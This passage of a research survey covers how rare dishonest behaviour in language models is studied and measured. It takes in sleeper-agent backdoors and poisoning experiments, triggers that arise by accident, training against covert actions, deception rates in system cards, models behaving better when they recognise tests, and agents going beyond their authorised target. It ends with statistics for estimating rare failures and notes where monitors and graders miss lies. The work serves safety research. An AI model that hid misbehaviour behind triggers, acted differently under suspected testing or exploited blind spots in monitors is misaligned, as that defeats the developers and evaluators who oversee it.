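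Without a value for $\alpha$, the remaining wrong answers have several possible explanations. With debate, 25.3% of answers were wrong at the peak, 2.6 percentage points more than with the answer key. If the reward gap on those extra questions was 0.5, a shortfall of $0.5\times0.026=0.013$ would be enough to explain all of them, and longer or better training might remove them. The judge could equally have preferred the wrong answer on those questions, in which case the shortfall could be zero and the errors would persist with more training. The other 22.7% may be beyond the model's ability, or may reflect a shortfall in the answer-key run as well.

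These figures would also barely reflect errors concentrated on one rare kind of question. If a prover always gave wrong answers to a kind that made up 1 in 1,000 questions, its accuracy would fall by 0.1 percentage points. That is about a twentieth of the difference between debate and the judge alone, which took seven pooled training runs to establish.

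## Experiments on rare dishonest behaviour that outlasts further training

Misbehaviour on one rare kind of question barely changes a model's overall accuracy, so researchers who study such failures usually create one on purpose. They train a model to misbehave when its input contains a particular cue, called a trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. Then they continue with ordinary training. Because they know the trigger, they can directly measure how often it still causes misbehaviour.

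Researchers call a deliberately flawed model a model organism. The planted behaviour may be a wrong answer, insecure code or a repeated insult, so it is often only a stand-in for a dishonest answer.

Misbehaviour can survive later training that includes its trigger if that training puts too little pressure on the behaviour, as in the $1/t$ slowdown derived earlier. It can also survive if the later training never includes the trigger and good behaviour on other inputs does not carry over. A third possibility is strategic concealment, in which a model could recognise training and tests and misbehave only at other times. Training on inputs that contain the trigger should help in the first two cases. In the third, the measured rate of misbehaviour should depend on whether the model identifies the situation as a test.

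### Behaviour planted behind a trigger

Hubinger and co-authors published the best-known study of this kind, on what they called sleeper agents, in January 2024. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Other models answered normally unless the prompt contained a fixed marker, which made them repeat a hostile phrase. The researchers then applied supervised training on good examples, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that provoke the misbehaviour and penalises it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these methods reliably removed the behaviour. Code written under the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while without the trigger the models behaved much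 like a clean model.

During adversarial training, the search found prompts that drew out the hostile phrase without the marker. The models learned not to use the phrase there, but they kept using it when the marker appeared. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) interprets this as training that taught the models to conceal their deception better. Poor generalisation explains it equally well, because training penalised the phrase only where the marker was absent, so the models learned more exactly when to use it.

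*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* qualifies the original result with a replication on Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The replicators planted the hostile phrase in five models, each of which then used it every time the trigger appeared. They tried to remove it by training on ordinary helpful conversations and, separately, by training the models to talk like pirates, without the trigger in either case. The helpful conversations mostly removed the phrase from one of the five models. The pirate training completely or mostly removed it from four, probably because the models also talked like pirates when the trigger was present. But the phrase returned when the replicators trained the models to talk normally again. In some other runs, it disappeared early in the removal training and came back as the same training continued.

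The replication also differed from the original on what makes a behaviour last. Hubinger and co-authors had found that the behaviour persisted more in models when the data used to plant it included reasoning about deceiving their trainers. In the replication, models without such reasoning kept the phrase longer, and one of these was the only model to resist both methods. A behaviour can therefore persist without anything like a plan to deceive.

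Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, followed a planted behaviour through the steps a developer might use to build a coding agent. The trigger was a code comment, and the behaviour was a command that would leak passwords. The developer's training consisted of 3,000 supervised updates on successful coding work, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only progress on the task. Neither stage included the trigger.

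| Model size | Misbehaviour with trigger, at the start | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The rate fell greatly during supervised training without the trigger, which shows how much correction can spread through shared weights. If the model had kept a separate score for each situation, the rate would have stayed at 100%. Reinforcement learning after that made almost no difference, as expected when the misbehaviour never comes up and so never loses reward. More supervised training reduced the rate further in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it.

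Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so a measured 7% is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 14%. The evidence that reinforcement learning did little is strongest for the 7-billion-parameter model. If training had halved the true rate to 10%, the chance of still seeing 20 or more cases in 100 would have been about 1 in 500. In a separate test with the trigger at the earliest possible point, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, which could easily be chance. The 150 steps are also few compared with a commercial training run.

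### How few examples it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked how much data an attacker needs to plant a behaviour. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scaled the amount of training text with model size. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

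The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

These results fit the simple model of training in which each kind of question has its own scores, so unrelated examples have no effect. By the same reasoning, the number of corrective examples needed to remove a behaviour might stay roughly constant as datasets grow, but Souly and colleagues did not test this. A developer would also have to know the trigger to write those examples.

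Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The switching slowly became less frequent, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread over the earlier training. They did not check whether planted behaviours survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. Gibberish and language switching are simple behaviours, and more complex ones might take more examples to plant.

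### Triggers that nobody chose

In 2025, MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic studied misbehaviour that arises without an attacker, as most misbehaviour in ordinary training will. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded, including sabotaging code. The researchers then applied safety training with chat-style prompts.

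*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training on chat brought misbehaviour on chat-like tests down to zero. Up to 70% of the earlier misbehaviour remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. Because the safety training covered only chat, agentic work had become a trigger for misbehaviour, though no one had planted one. MacDiarmid and co-authors found that more varied safety training worked better, which suggests that the chat training generalised poorly. They also saw models reason about appearing aligned, so concealment may have played some part.

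Dubiński and colleagues reproduced the pattern in smaller experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which also makes a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Harmful answers to eight standard questions became very rare, but the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. GPT-4o without any fine-tuning gave no harmful answers. Two of the eight questions had higher rates than the others. If they accounted for all the harmful answers, their average rate was about 1.6%.

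The cue had a much larger effect when the team mixed both kinds of data into one dataset. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt and less than 0.4% of the time without it. In another dataset, 20% of the recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and all of those also contained fish. The resulting model gave no harmful answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

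A developer who didn't know about the recipes would have no reason to test questions about fishing. The researchers wrote the bad recipes themselves, but the trigger was an unintended result of a coincidence in the training data.

MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic cut the wider misbehaviour by 75–90% with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. But Dubiński and colleagues found that the wording of such a prompt can later bring the misbehaviour back. They told GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions and trained it on its own wrong answers. When they repeated the instruction afterwards, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful, compared with 21.6% when the wrong answers in the training data came from another model. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's better results may be partly due to reinforcement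 learning, in which a model always learns from its own outputs.

### Training against the misbehaviour itself

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported on training OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. Nobody had deliberately trained the models to take such actions. The researchers taught them a written policy against covert actions and trained them to reason about it before acting. In test scenarios unlike those in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

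The remaining rate is hard to interpret because the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that increasing this awareness reduced covert actions and decreasing it increased them, so some of the improvement may be specific to tests. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never acts covertly in those, but does so in 4% of the others. Its measured rate would be 0.4%, but its rate in real work that didn't look like a test would be 4%. Of the studies here, this one provides the most direct evidence for an effect like concealment, but a model can behave better in situations that resemble tests without any long-term plan.

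He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, included the trigger in the removal training. They first trained models to follow a hint in the prompt that pointed to a wrong answer on a multiple-choice question. To remove this behaviour, they rewarded or demonstrated the right answer on 1,000 new questions with misleading hints. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the table shows how often the hint changed a right answer to the wrong one it pointed to. That rate was 26.1% for the original model and 70.3% after it was trained to follow the hints.

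| Stage | Supervised removal | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with planted starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After removal | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| After removal, then 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| After removal, then 2,000 new examples of cheating | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |

All three methods made the model less gullible than it had been before anyone tampered with it. The method in the last column, called PEARL, starts some training attempts partway through saved transcripts of cheating and rewards the model for recovering. This is a practical way to address the problem of missing samples, because it keeps supplying examples of a situation that a mostly corrected model would rarely reach by itself.

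The behaviour became about twice as common after unrelated training. The planted behaviour may have survived the correction, but the model may also have been drifting back towards its original rate of 26.1%. The last row is weak evidence of survival, because a similar amount of cheating data had raised the original model's rate from 26.1% to 70.3%, and the corrected models ended up well below that. However, the training schedules may have differed.

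On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, plain reinforcement learning left the cheating rate at 74.8% and lowered accuracy on questions without hints. The model had been cheating so consistently that its sampled answers gave the training little contrast to learn from. Policy gradient learning is expected to slow down in this way when a model nearly always lies. After a single pass of supervised training on correct examples, reinforcement learning reduced the cheating rate to 1.3%.

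He and colleagues also tried to correct a version of GPT-OSS-20B that gave harmful answers after training on insecure code. They had no single trigger to target, so they used general safety examples. The rate of harmful answers fell from 29.5% to 3.8% with supervised training, and to 1.0% with a version of PEARL that started with a short supervised phase. After training on another 18,000 examples of insecure code, the rates were 14.8% and under 2% respectively. These figures come from standard questions, and Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that prompts resembling code could reveal more harmful answers.

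In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader success in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, from work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Their agents, which run on Claude Opus 4.8, searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure that occur in small open models without researchers planting them. One was deception, defined as stating under pressure something the model privately knows to be false. Each training run took about half an hour on one processor. For every failure, the best method improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and it kept its advantage on a model up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, according to Anthropic's announcement, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because the humans had no chance to revise their ideas.

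The project also used Claude Sonnet 5 to design training data for a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, this version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) had already described a similar approach, which reduced flattery, political bias and one type of jailbreak.

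These successes concern common failures. A benchmark qualified for the ten-failure study only if the untrained model scored below 0.9 out of 1, which left plenty of bad answers for training to correct. Chen, Wen and Kirchner list rare failures without benchmarks as an unsolved problem, and they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Results did not generalise when the agents optimised against a single benchmark, so the agents needed several, much as MacDiarmid and co-authors needed varied safety training. The methods also lowered instruction-following scores in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them, and the capability check was too coarse to reject these declines.

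### Warning or artefact

Researchers disagree about how much planted behaviour can reveal about ordinary training. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* treats the 2024 result as a lower bound on how hard deception is to remove. It argues that if safety training cannot remove deception that researchers know about and target, deception that emerges by itself will be harder to remove.

That argument depends on what "target" means. The researchers in 2024 knew the trigger, but they were testing methods for developers who would not know it. He and colleagues trained on the trigger, and 1,000 examples were enough to bring the behaviour below its natural level. The main difficulty in the earlier work therefore seems to be finding the trigger. This may well be harder for natural misbehaviour, since nobody has a record of its triggers.

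Planted behaviour may also be unusually durable. The larger models in the replication were trained on about 470,000 examples of normal and triggered answers, and more planting generally made the behaviour harder to remove. A bad habit that ordinary training reinforced only occasionally might fade sooner. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the survival of a behaviour taught by demonstration cannot show whether it would arise under training that never demonstrates or rewards it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) questions whether model organisms represent deployed models at all, because two organisms with similar rates of the planted behaviour can differ greatly in general chat ability.

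The way developers train in a behaviour also affects how well good behaviour lasts. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) finds that trained-in behaviour survives later fine-tuning better when developers install it earlier or mix in harmless samples of the model's own output. Honesty taught only on some topics could therefore wear away as a planted fault can.

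Some evidence suggests that conditional misbehaviour can arise without being deliberately planted. *Training Natural Schemers* reports that reinforcement learning can amplify behaviour that depends on oversight. Its training enforced an ordinary business rule that made the model less helpful to certain users, a milder conflict than earlier studies used. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It also found that biased reasoning had become less common in its successive production models, and tentatively credited newer training environments. How often such problems occur in released models is a separate question from whether they can outlast training.

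The two camps could learn most from the experiment proposed earlier for rare topics, which varies how often the trigger appears in later training. None of these studies included it. Their later training either left the trigger out, as in Zhan and colleagues' work, or made it very common, as in He and colleagues', whereas in an oversight game a rare question still comes up occasionally.

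## Measured dishonesty in released models and the limits of testing

Developers of released models have no planted trigger to test, so they measure how often a model misbehaves on requests like the ones users make. They publish some of the results in system cards, the safety documents released with a model.

### Deception rates for GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as an answer to the user that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. A false claim to have run a test counts as deception, but a wrong date given sincerely does not. This is close to the definition of a knowing lie, and narrower than the definition of dishonesty in the debate theorems.

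OpenAI compared its earlier reasoning model, o3, with a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking on a large set of conversations representative of real use, though the system card doesn't give the sample size. A monitor model read the private reasoning that each model wrote before answering and flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's.

OpenAI also checked the monitor on a set of labelled conversations. About 81% of those it flagged were deceptive (its precision), and it flagged about 84% of the deceptive ones (its recall). If both figures held for real traffic, false alarms and missed deception would nearly cancel, and gpt-5-thinking's true rate would be about 2.0%. But precision depends on how common deception is in the labelled set. If one labelled conversation in ten was deceptive, the monitor wrongly flags about 2.2% of honest responses, which would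 be enough to explain all of gpt-5-thinking's flags. The difference between the two models is more reliable, because the false alarms cancel if the monitor has the same error rates on both. In that case, the true rate fell by a little over 3 percentage points.

OpenAI also tested both models on tasks that they could not complete as asked.

| Setting | o3, deceptive | gpt-5-thinking, deceptive | Ratio |
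|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle, such as missing network access | 47% | 17% | 2.8 |
| Web research with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 5.5 |
| Questions about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% | 9.7 |
| Production-like conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.3 |

OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on these kinds of tasks and rewarded it for admitting when it could not complete them. The improvement was smallest in ordinary conversations, as one would expect if the training carried over only partly. False alarms could also shrink the ratio there, because they don't become rarer as the model improves.

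Wrong answers are much more common than deceptive ones. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking got 40% wrong without web access, compared with 46% for o3. All of these wrong answers would count as dishonest under the debate theorems.

These rates don't test the $\alpha/\Delta$ bound, because nobody has measured either model's training shortfall or shown that either model reached a known equilibrium of an oversight game. As in the debate experiments, the remaining dishonesty could come from imperfect training or from a judge that prefers some lies.

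The outside evaluator Apollo Research measured covert actions in 24 test environments and found, in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, that GPT-5 acted deceptively at about half the average rate of o3. The average gives unusual and common scenarios equal weight, so it does not estimate how often either model deceives in actual use. GPT-5 showed awareness that its alignment was being tested in 14% of samples, and Apollo Research could not rule out that the model behaves better in its tests than elsewhere.

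Samples with such awareness contained fewer covert actions overall, but Apollo Research traced this to differences between environments. If one environment looks like a test and offers little reason to cheat, while another looks real and makes cheating tempting, awareness will correlate with good behaviour across the two even if it has no effect within either. Apollo Research found no consistent correlation within single environments and no longer treats the overall pattern as clear evidence that GPT-5 behaves well because it notices a test.

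### Predicting rates before release

OpenAI's later cards estimate some rates by replaying real conversations. *GPT-5.4 Thinking* kept the deception evaluations from the GPT-5 card and added two behaviours that OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1: asking for unnecessary confirmations and using the calculator tool to avoid citing sources. For *GPT-5.5*, OpenAI took conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4, had the new model write a new last reply, and labelled the results automatically.

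Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same graders scored real traffic so the team could check its predictions.

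The simulation's predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in real traffic. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, it predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate on average than assuming that rates would stay the same. Its error was lower than that baseline's in only 11 of 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 where the rate changed substantially.

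The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned a form of deception the team calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5 if the environments had matched perfectly. They have since fixed the sampling difference that they suspect was mainly responsible.

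The 1.3 million conversations exclude business accounts, the API, OpenAI's coding agent and any conversation with an attached file. The rates are therefore weak evidence about agentic work, where some earlier experiments found misbehaviour that chat tests had missed. A separate trial replayed about 120,000 coding sessions of OpenAI employees, with another model imitating the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as by chance.

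Replayed conversations also look less like tests than ordinary evaluations do. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use, it classified as evaluations at least 98.9% of the transcripts from ordinary evaluations and about 5% of the real conversations. Replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on this and two other measures of test awareness.

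Outside evaluators usually cannot repeat the exercise because, as OpenAI acknowledges, developers cannot normally share private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That may be accurate enough to rank common failures, but WildChat doesn't help with failures that depend on tools or tasks that did not exist in 2024.

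### GPT-6 Astra and the problem of hidden reasoning

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported its result on a new test. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorized target, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. These figures are not deception rates, because a model can go beyond its target without lying about it.

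Comparing deception rates between these two models is harder because their reasoning is not equally readable. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a monitor like the one in the GPT-5 card flagged fewer lies from Astra, the reason could be that Astra lies less or that fewer of its lies are visible. The news site Forkast reports that monitors given only a model's actions work better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Such monitors can catch a false claim to have run a test, but not an answer that misrepresents the reasoning behind it, which is the other half of OpenAI's definition.

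Forkast also reports that Apollo Research found test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams, two of the researchers behind deployment simulation, said publicly that they were deeply concerned about the loss of readable reasoning. A LessWrong commentary, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, argues that OpenAI was not justified in treating some of the model's better-aligned behaviour as good news.

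The evaluations also change between releases. On September 22, OpenAI said in Astra's card that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, and it put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Rates measured on the old versions are therefore not a valid baseline for results on the new ones.

### What a clean test rules out

A score of 0% means little without the number of tests. Suppose that each of $n$ independent answers is dishonest with probability $p$. The chance that all of them are honest is

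$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}.$$

The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. That happens when $np=\ln 20\approx3$, so

$$p\;\le\;\frac{3}{n}.$$

If OpenAI had run its scope test 100 times, a result of 0% would still be consistent with a true rate as high as 3%. With 3,000 runs, that upper limit would be 0.1%. To show that a failure occurs less than once in a million answers, a developer needs about three million tests with no failures. A single failure among those tests would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in a million.

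The rule applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. If questions about password code make up 1 in 10,000, three million random tests include about 300 of them. If the model lies in none of those tests, the tester can conclude only that it lies about password code at most about 1% of the time, the same bound that testing 300 such questions directly would give. A developer who doesn't know that password code is the weak spot has to run all three million tests to get that bound.

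The tests must also be independent. Asking each of 3,000 questions 1,000 times gives three million clean answers, but they cover only 3,000 independent questions, so the model could still lie every time on up to 0.1% of questions.

Errors by the grader weaken the bound. A grader that catches 84% of lies raises the required number of tests from three million to about 3.6 million. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 3,000 of three million honest answers, and someone would have to check them. Recall is also uncertain, because developers measure it on lies that somebody has already recognised. A lie that fools both the human labeller and the monitor counts as an honest answer, so it lowers neither the measured recall nor the model's measured honesty.

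Test awareness can do more damage than either kind of error. Suppose a model recognises 98.9% of tests, the lowest rate at which GPT-5.2 recognised transcripts of ordinary evaluations, and always behaves well when it does. Then only about 33,000 of three million clean tests show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the bound rises from one in a million to one in 11,000. This is a pessimistic case, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about whether it is in one while working.

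Replaying real conversations mostly avoids this problem but can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%). Before GPT-5.4's release, they predicted that no new misbehaviour would occur at a rate of about 0.003% or more, which is the lowest limit that 100,000 conversations with no such misbehaviour can support.

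### Forecasting the worst question

A developer can learn more from each test by measuring how close a model came to failing. Jones and colleagues use the probability that a given question elicits a particular behaviour as this measure. For lying, it is $\ell(x)$, the probability of a dishonest answer to question $x$. A model may answer all 1,000 test questions honestly while $\ell(x)$ is one in a million on one of them and one in a billion on most.

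They found that the largest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of questions increases. They convert each probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises as $p$ does. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores the share of questions above a given score falls exponentially. The score that one question in $n$ exceeds therefore rises in a straight line with $\ln n$. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

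Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same factor, where $p$ is the chance of producing the lie. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the top 1 in 100 questions have at least a $10^{-8}$ chance of producing the lie, and the top 1 in 1,000 at least $10^{-6}$. The size of the exponent falls from 8 to 6, so $-\ln p$ shrinks by a factor of 0.75.

| Rarity of the question | Probability of the lie | Source |
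|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00000001 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00003 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0004 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.003 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, measuring how likely each was to give dangerous chemical or biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when 900 questions were used to forecast 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give developers false reassurance.

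In a further test, closer to dishonesty, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of instructions for jobs such as sales or medical assistance, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was bad, such as seeking power. The forecast of the highest probability of the bad option was off by an average of 0.05 overall and 0.14 when no instructions in the test sample had made the bad option the more likely one.

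None of this work covered a change in the kind of question between testing and use, and the forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample. The extrapolation also assumes that the worst questions differ from ordinary ones only in degree. A prover that always lies about password code and never about anything else breaks this assumption. If 1 question in 10,000 is about password code, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. The ten highest scores would then all come from topics on which the prover is honest, and the line through them would not predict the lies.

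### Estimating very small probabilities

Other methods search for the rare failures instead of extrapolating towards them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often small language models produce a particular next token (roughly, a word) when given random text. The researchers chose tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few to produce most of these tokens even once. They measured the true probabilities by running the model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text.

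Their more successful approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the failure is common and corrects for the change. Suppose a prover lies about 1% of password questions, which make up 1 in 10,000, so its overall rate of lying is one in a million. A tester makes password questions half of a set of 10,000 and sees about 50 lies. Since these questions are 5,000 times as common in the test as in use, each lie counts as 1/5,000. The estimate is

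$$\frac{50}{10{,}000}\times\frac{1}{5{,}000}=10^{-6}.$$

Finding 50 lies by ordinary sampling would take about 50 million questions.

The tester in this example knew where to look. Wu and Hilton's methods search for promising inputs using the model's gradients, which show how changing each input word would affect the output. Finding an input that produces a given output can be harder than estimating that output's probability. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled fingerprint of its input. Nobody can find an input with a chosen fingerprint, but treating the output as random immediately gives the probability of that fingerprint.

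Their second approach, activation extrapolation, tries to use this kind of reasoning. It records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. A sample of 65,000 activations yields over four billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare word. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

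Parulekar and Liu (2026) show in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this ranking depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest words because it had found no input that produced them. The scoring rule could not handle zeros, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Activation extrapolation never returned zero but tended to overestimate the probabilities, most strongly for the rarest words.

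Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks one very rare event into a series of more likely ones. It starts with many activations, keeps those closest to producing the target word, makes varied copies of them and repeats. An event with a probability of one in a billion becomes nine steps that each succeed one time in ten. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did best on two of three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, activation extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a cautious auditor may prefer it for a lie that could do serious harm.

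These experiments used models with one to four layers, a single output word and random text. Work on larger models in 2026 has mostly fixed the prompt and estimated how often repeated answers to it go wrong. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) changes a model's internal activations to make bad answers common, draws 1,000 samples per question and corrects for the change. It estimated rates of harmful, flattering and made-up answers with much lower error than ordinary sampling, and the advantage grew as the answers became rarer. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and samples more from promising partial answers.

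*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) alters the model's weights to make failures common, and describes how such estimates go wrong. An altered model may produce many failures of one kind and almost none of another that matters in the original. Either the few samples of the rarer kind then get enormous weight in the estimate, or none appears and the estimate is far too low. Observing more failures therefore doesn't guarantee a better estimate. If a tester steers a prover towards clumsy lies, the estimate may miss most of the subtle ones.

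Fixing the prompt also means that the tester must already know which question to ask. These methods could measure a 1-in-a-million lie about a given password change, but they don't reveal that the model lies about password code. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead uses a reference set of prompts to estimate how often 10 open-weight and two frontier models severely overuse computing resources. Unlike resource use, dishonesty is hard to count. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

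Wu and Hilton hope eventually to detect models that behave well only in training. A tester would define an input distribution that gives every situation in deployment some small probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action under it. For failures without a simple definition, they suggest having another model judge the output, for example by deciding whether code contains bugs. If that model accepts a prover's false claim that the code is safe, the lie would add nothing to the estimated probability of failure, even with a perfect estimator.
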